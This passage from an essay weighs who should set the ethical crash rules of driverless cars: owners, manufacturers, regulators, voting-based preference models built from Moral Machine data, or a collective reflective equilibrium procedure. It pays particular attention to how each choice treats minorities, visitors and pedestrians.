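If the sales figures are right, this argument is hard to rebut. About 77% of UK participants would buy a car with at least one of the three rules, 30 percentage points more than the 47%. If human drivers would kill 250 people a year in the country of 10 million and driverless cars are 90% safer, replacing another 30% of driving with driverless cars would prevent about 68 deaths a year. Selfish settings would cause at most 4 additional deaths a year.

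But the survey can't establish that 77% would buy a driverless car. Each question about a mandatory rule described a world in which all cars followed it. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they would buy a car if their neighbours could set theirs to sacrifice pedestrians. Someone who wants all cars to save pedestrians might be happy with that rule but appalled if owners could choose their own settings. The researchers suggest that governments could allow personal settings at first, then impose a single setting once driverless cars had replaced most others.

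### Manufacturers and regulators

If nobody else chooses a setting, the manufacturer does. Kirchmair objects to the German act for this reason. Manufacturers do have a claim to make some of these decisions, because they know what their sensors can distinguish and may have to answer in court for what the cars do. For example, an engineer should decide how large a gap between two paths the car needs before it changes course.

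That expertise doesn't extend to deciding how much a cyclist's risk should count against a passenger's. Manufacturers also face a prisoner's dilemma. If one company gives pedestrians equal weight and its rival promises to protect the buyer, the rival may win customers. Robotaxi operators perhaps have less reason to favour passengers, because they need a city's permission to operate and could lose it after a single notorious crash. But this incentive depends on people outside the company finding out which rule its cars follow.

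A regulator can remove the competition by binding every company to the same rule. Its authority comes from an elected legislature, and voters who dislike the rule can try to change it. Regulation also makes it clearer who has to justify the result. Dignum points out that users become accountable when they control a system, whereas institutions are accountable under regulation.

Bracanović objects to mandatory settings because they replace a person's own moral decision with the state's, in the situations where that decision matters most, and because they use some people merely as a means of saving others. He argues that a democratic vote doesn't remove these objections, since a majority can be wrong. He also raises the utilitarian worry that cars that sacrifice people might spread fear, just as killing one healthy patient to give organs to five others would make everyone afraid of hospitals.

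The hospital comparison is weak because a healthy patient is safe until the doctor decides to kill them, whereas everyone on the road is already in some danger from cars. A rule that saves more people reduces that danger for most of them. Bracanović proposes that cars should have no rules at all for choosing between lives, but always braking in lane is also a rule, and someone has to choose it.

The more practical danger is that the regulator chooses badly, and a mistaken rule would apply to every car in the country. Regulators can also be too cautious to choose, as when Germany's legislators left open whether cars may consider the number of lives at stake.

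### Voters, or a model of them

A referendum could choose a general rule, but voters can't decide each crash as it happens. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that predicts how people would vote. It has four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** They used 18,254,285 decisions by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine website.
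2. **Learn each person's preferences.** The software describes each group at risk by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether people are crossing legally. It then estimates how much weight each participant gives to each feature.
3. **Combine the preferences.** It averages everyone's weights to make a single model, because a car has no time to consult a million separate ones.
4. **Choose.** In a dilemma, the car scores each option with the averaged weights and takes the one with the highest score.

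For the second step, if $x$ and $z$ are the features of two options and $\beta$ is a person's list of weights, the probability that this person prefers $x$ is:

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so larger weights mean that a person answers more consistently.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that many common voting rules would pick the same winner from the averaged model, so the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The averaging does matter, as an invented example with three voters shows. A car can save either one child or two older people:

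| Voter | Weight of a child | Weight of an older person | Whom the car should save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | The older people (1.6 against 1) |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | The older people (1.6 against 1) |
| C | 5 | 1 | The child (5 against 2) |
| Average | 2.33 | 0.87 | The child (2.33 against 1.73) |

Two of the three voters lean towards saving the older people, but the car saves the child because C's weights are larger. The system gives decisive voters more influence than hesitant ones, although hesitation may be a sign that someone has understood the problem.

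In tests on the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same option as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options. This suggests that the averaging loses little, but it can't show that the individual models were right. Each person had made only about 14 choices, very few for estimating 23 weights. In a separate test with simulated voters and only 10 features, models based on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time.

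Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects minorities. They imagined a population of two groups, each with members who all agree, and gave everyone's weights the same overall size. The minority then wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. By their formula, a 30% minority that disagrees with the majority on half of all possible choices wins about 26% of those disputes. If the groups disagree on five choices in six, it wins only about 13%.

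The minority does even worse if people answer strategically. Suppose the majority wants children to count slightly more than adults, and the minority wants them to count the same. The majority can pretend to want a huge difference, so that the average comes out at the slight difference it wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less united than this, and Moral Machine players had no reason to lie, but they might have one if cars were going to follow their answers. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds that such a system needs protection against people who vote several times.

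One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes. But the person picked might be a racist, and few people would accept a lottery as the basis for life-and-death rules.

A modelled vote also depends on who is in the sample. The Moral Machine's players volunteered and were mostly young men. Averaging across many voters doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them share, though Noothigattu and colleagues expected it to cancel out much of the noise from careless answers. The 23 features include characters of both sexes and several professions, so the averaged weights would favour some of these people over others. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious, and they apply the vote only when legal constraints haven't settled the matter. A developer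 could delete the offending features, but would then be overruling the voters.

The same method looks better in a smaller setting. Some of the researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. These people knew what they were voting on and had a stake in it. A city could recruit cyclists, wheelchair users and taxi passengers in the same way, but it would still need to limit what they could choose.

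### Testing public attitudes before using them

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a procedure that takes public opinion seriously without always following it. They adapt Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In CREP, the judgements come from the public, and the aim is to arrive at a policy.

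Researchers first collect people's attitudes and screen them. They discard answers that depend on wording or mood, check that the sample represents the population, and compare what people say with what they do, because the two can differ widely. In surveys that Savulescu and colleagues cite, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

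Where possible, citizens' juries then discuss the question. These small groups of ordinary people hear evidence before they give a view. Finally, policymakers and experts compare the screened attitudes with the main ethical theories. If an attitude fits several theories, it has a strong claim to shape policy. If no reasonable theory supports it, they reject it however popular it is. The resulting policy must still go through the normal democratic process.

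Savulescu and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine. They reject the preference for saving women because utilitarianism, contractualism and Kantian ethics all give no reason for it. They accept the preference for saving more people because utilitarians, contractualists and nearly everyone else support it, although a strict Kantian might toss a coin.

The preference for the young is harder to judge because ethical theories disagree about it. Utilitarians would generally support it, since a young person has more life ahead. Contractualists, who ask what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance, probably would too. The Kantian view, which the German commission's rules reflect, forbids it. Savulescu and colleagues cite the lifeboat survey about newborns, in which people favoured the infant who would live much longer but tended to choose a coin toss when the difference was small.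 They therefore suggest that a rule might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

A car could follow that rule more easily than a rule based on exact ages, because its sensors would only have to recognise large differences. But the preference may not be reliable enough to base a rule on. Although Savulescu and colleagues considered the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because so many people from different backgrounds took part, Bigman and Gray's surveys and the Moral Machine's own sliders gave opposite results on age. A preference that changes this much with the format of the question hasn't passed CREP's first test.

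If experts choose which moral theories count, they also have a lot of power over the result. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers consider serious candidates, and the three they use all come from Western philosophy. A panel in China or Japan might add Confucian ethics, with its respect for elders, and interpret the same survey differently.

CREP has no formula for cases where serious theories disagree, but it gives public attitudes more influence in those cases. This makes it useful for deciding which settings may vary between regions. A preference for one sex would fail everywhere, but a preference for children could pass in one country and fail in another where fewer people held it after careful thought. Companies in the EU couldn't act on a result in favour of children, so it would be a reason to ask legislators to change the law.

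Savulescu and colleagues oppose letting owners choose freely because they think owners would program their cars to save their own families. Savulescu also co-wrote the UK–Japan study, which recommends some free choice because it might increase sales. The two positions are consistent only if personal settings are a temporary way to get safer cars onto the road.

### People who have no say

The table compares how these procedures treat three groups that could easily lose out.

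| Who chooses | Minorities | Visitors | Pedestrians who never use the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | No protection if owners favour people like themselves | A say only over a car they ride in | No say |
| Manufacturers | Whatever the company decides | No say | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Regulators | Anti-discrimination law, where courts enforce it | The same published rule, but no vote | A vote for the legislature |
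| Modelled voters | Fewer wins than their share of the population | No say if the sample is local | An equal say, if the sample includes them |
| CREP | Experts reject prejudice that no serious theory supports | Most theories count their lives equally, but juries rarely include them | A place on the jury, if it represents all residents |

Taking part doesn't by itself protect a minority under any procedure in the table, because the others can outvote its members. A hard constraint against shifting danger onto them has to come first, and the people choosing a local setting must not be able to remove it. The constraint should also cover visitors, who can't vote to change the rule after they go home.

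The size of a citizens' jury matters too. If 10% of a city's residents have a disability that makes crossing the road slower, a randomly chosen jury of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them:

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

With 50 members, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A city that can't afford a jury that large could reserve places for people who cross slowly and others whom a bad setting would put most at risk. It should choose jurors from everyone who uses its streets, not from a list of car owners or robotaxi customers, who already have some influence over the company because it wants their money.
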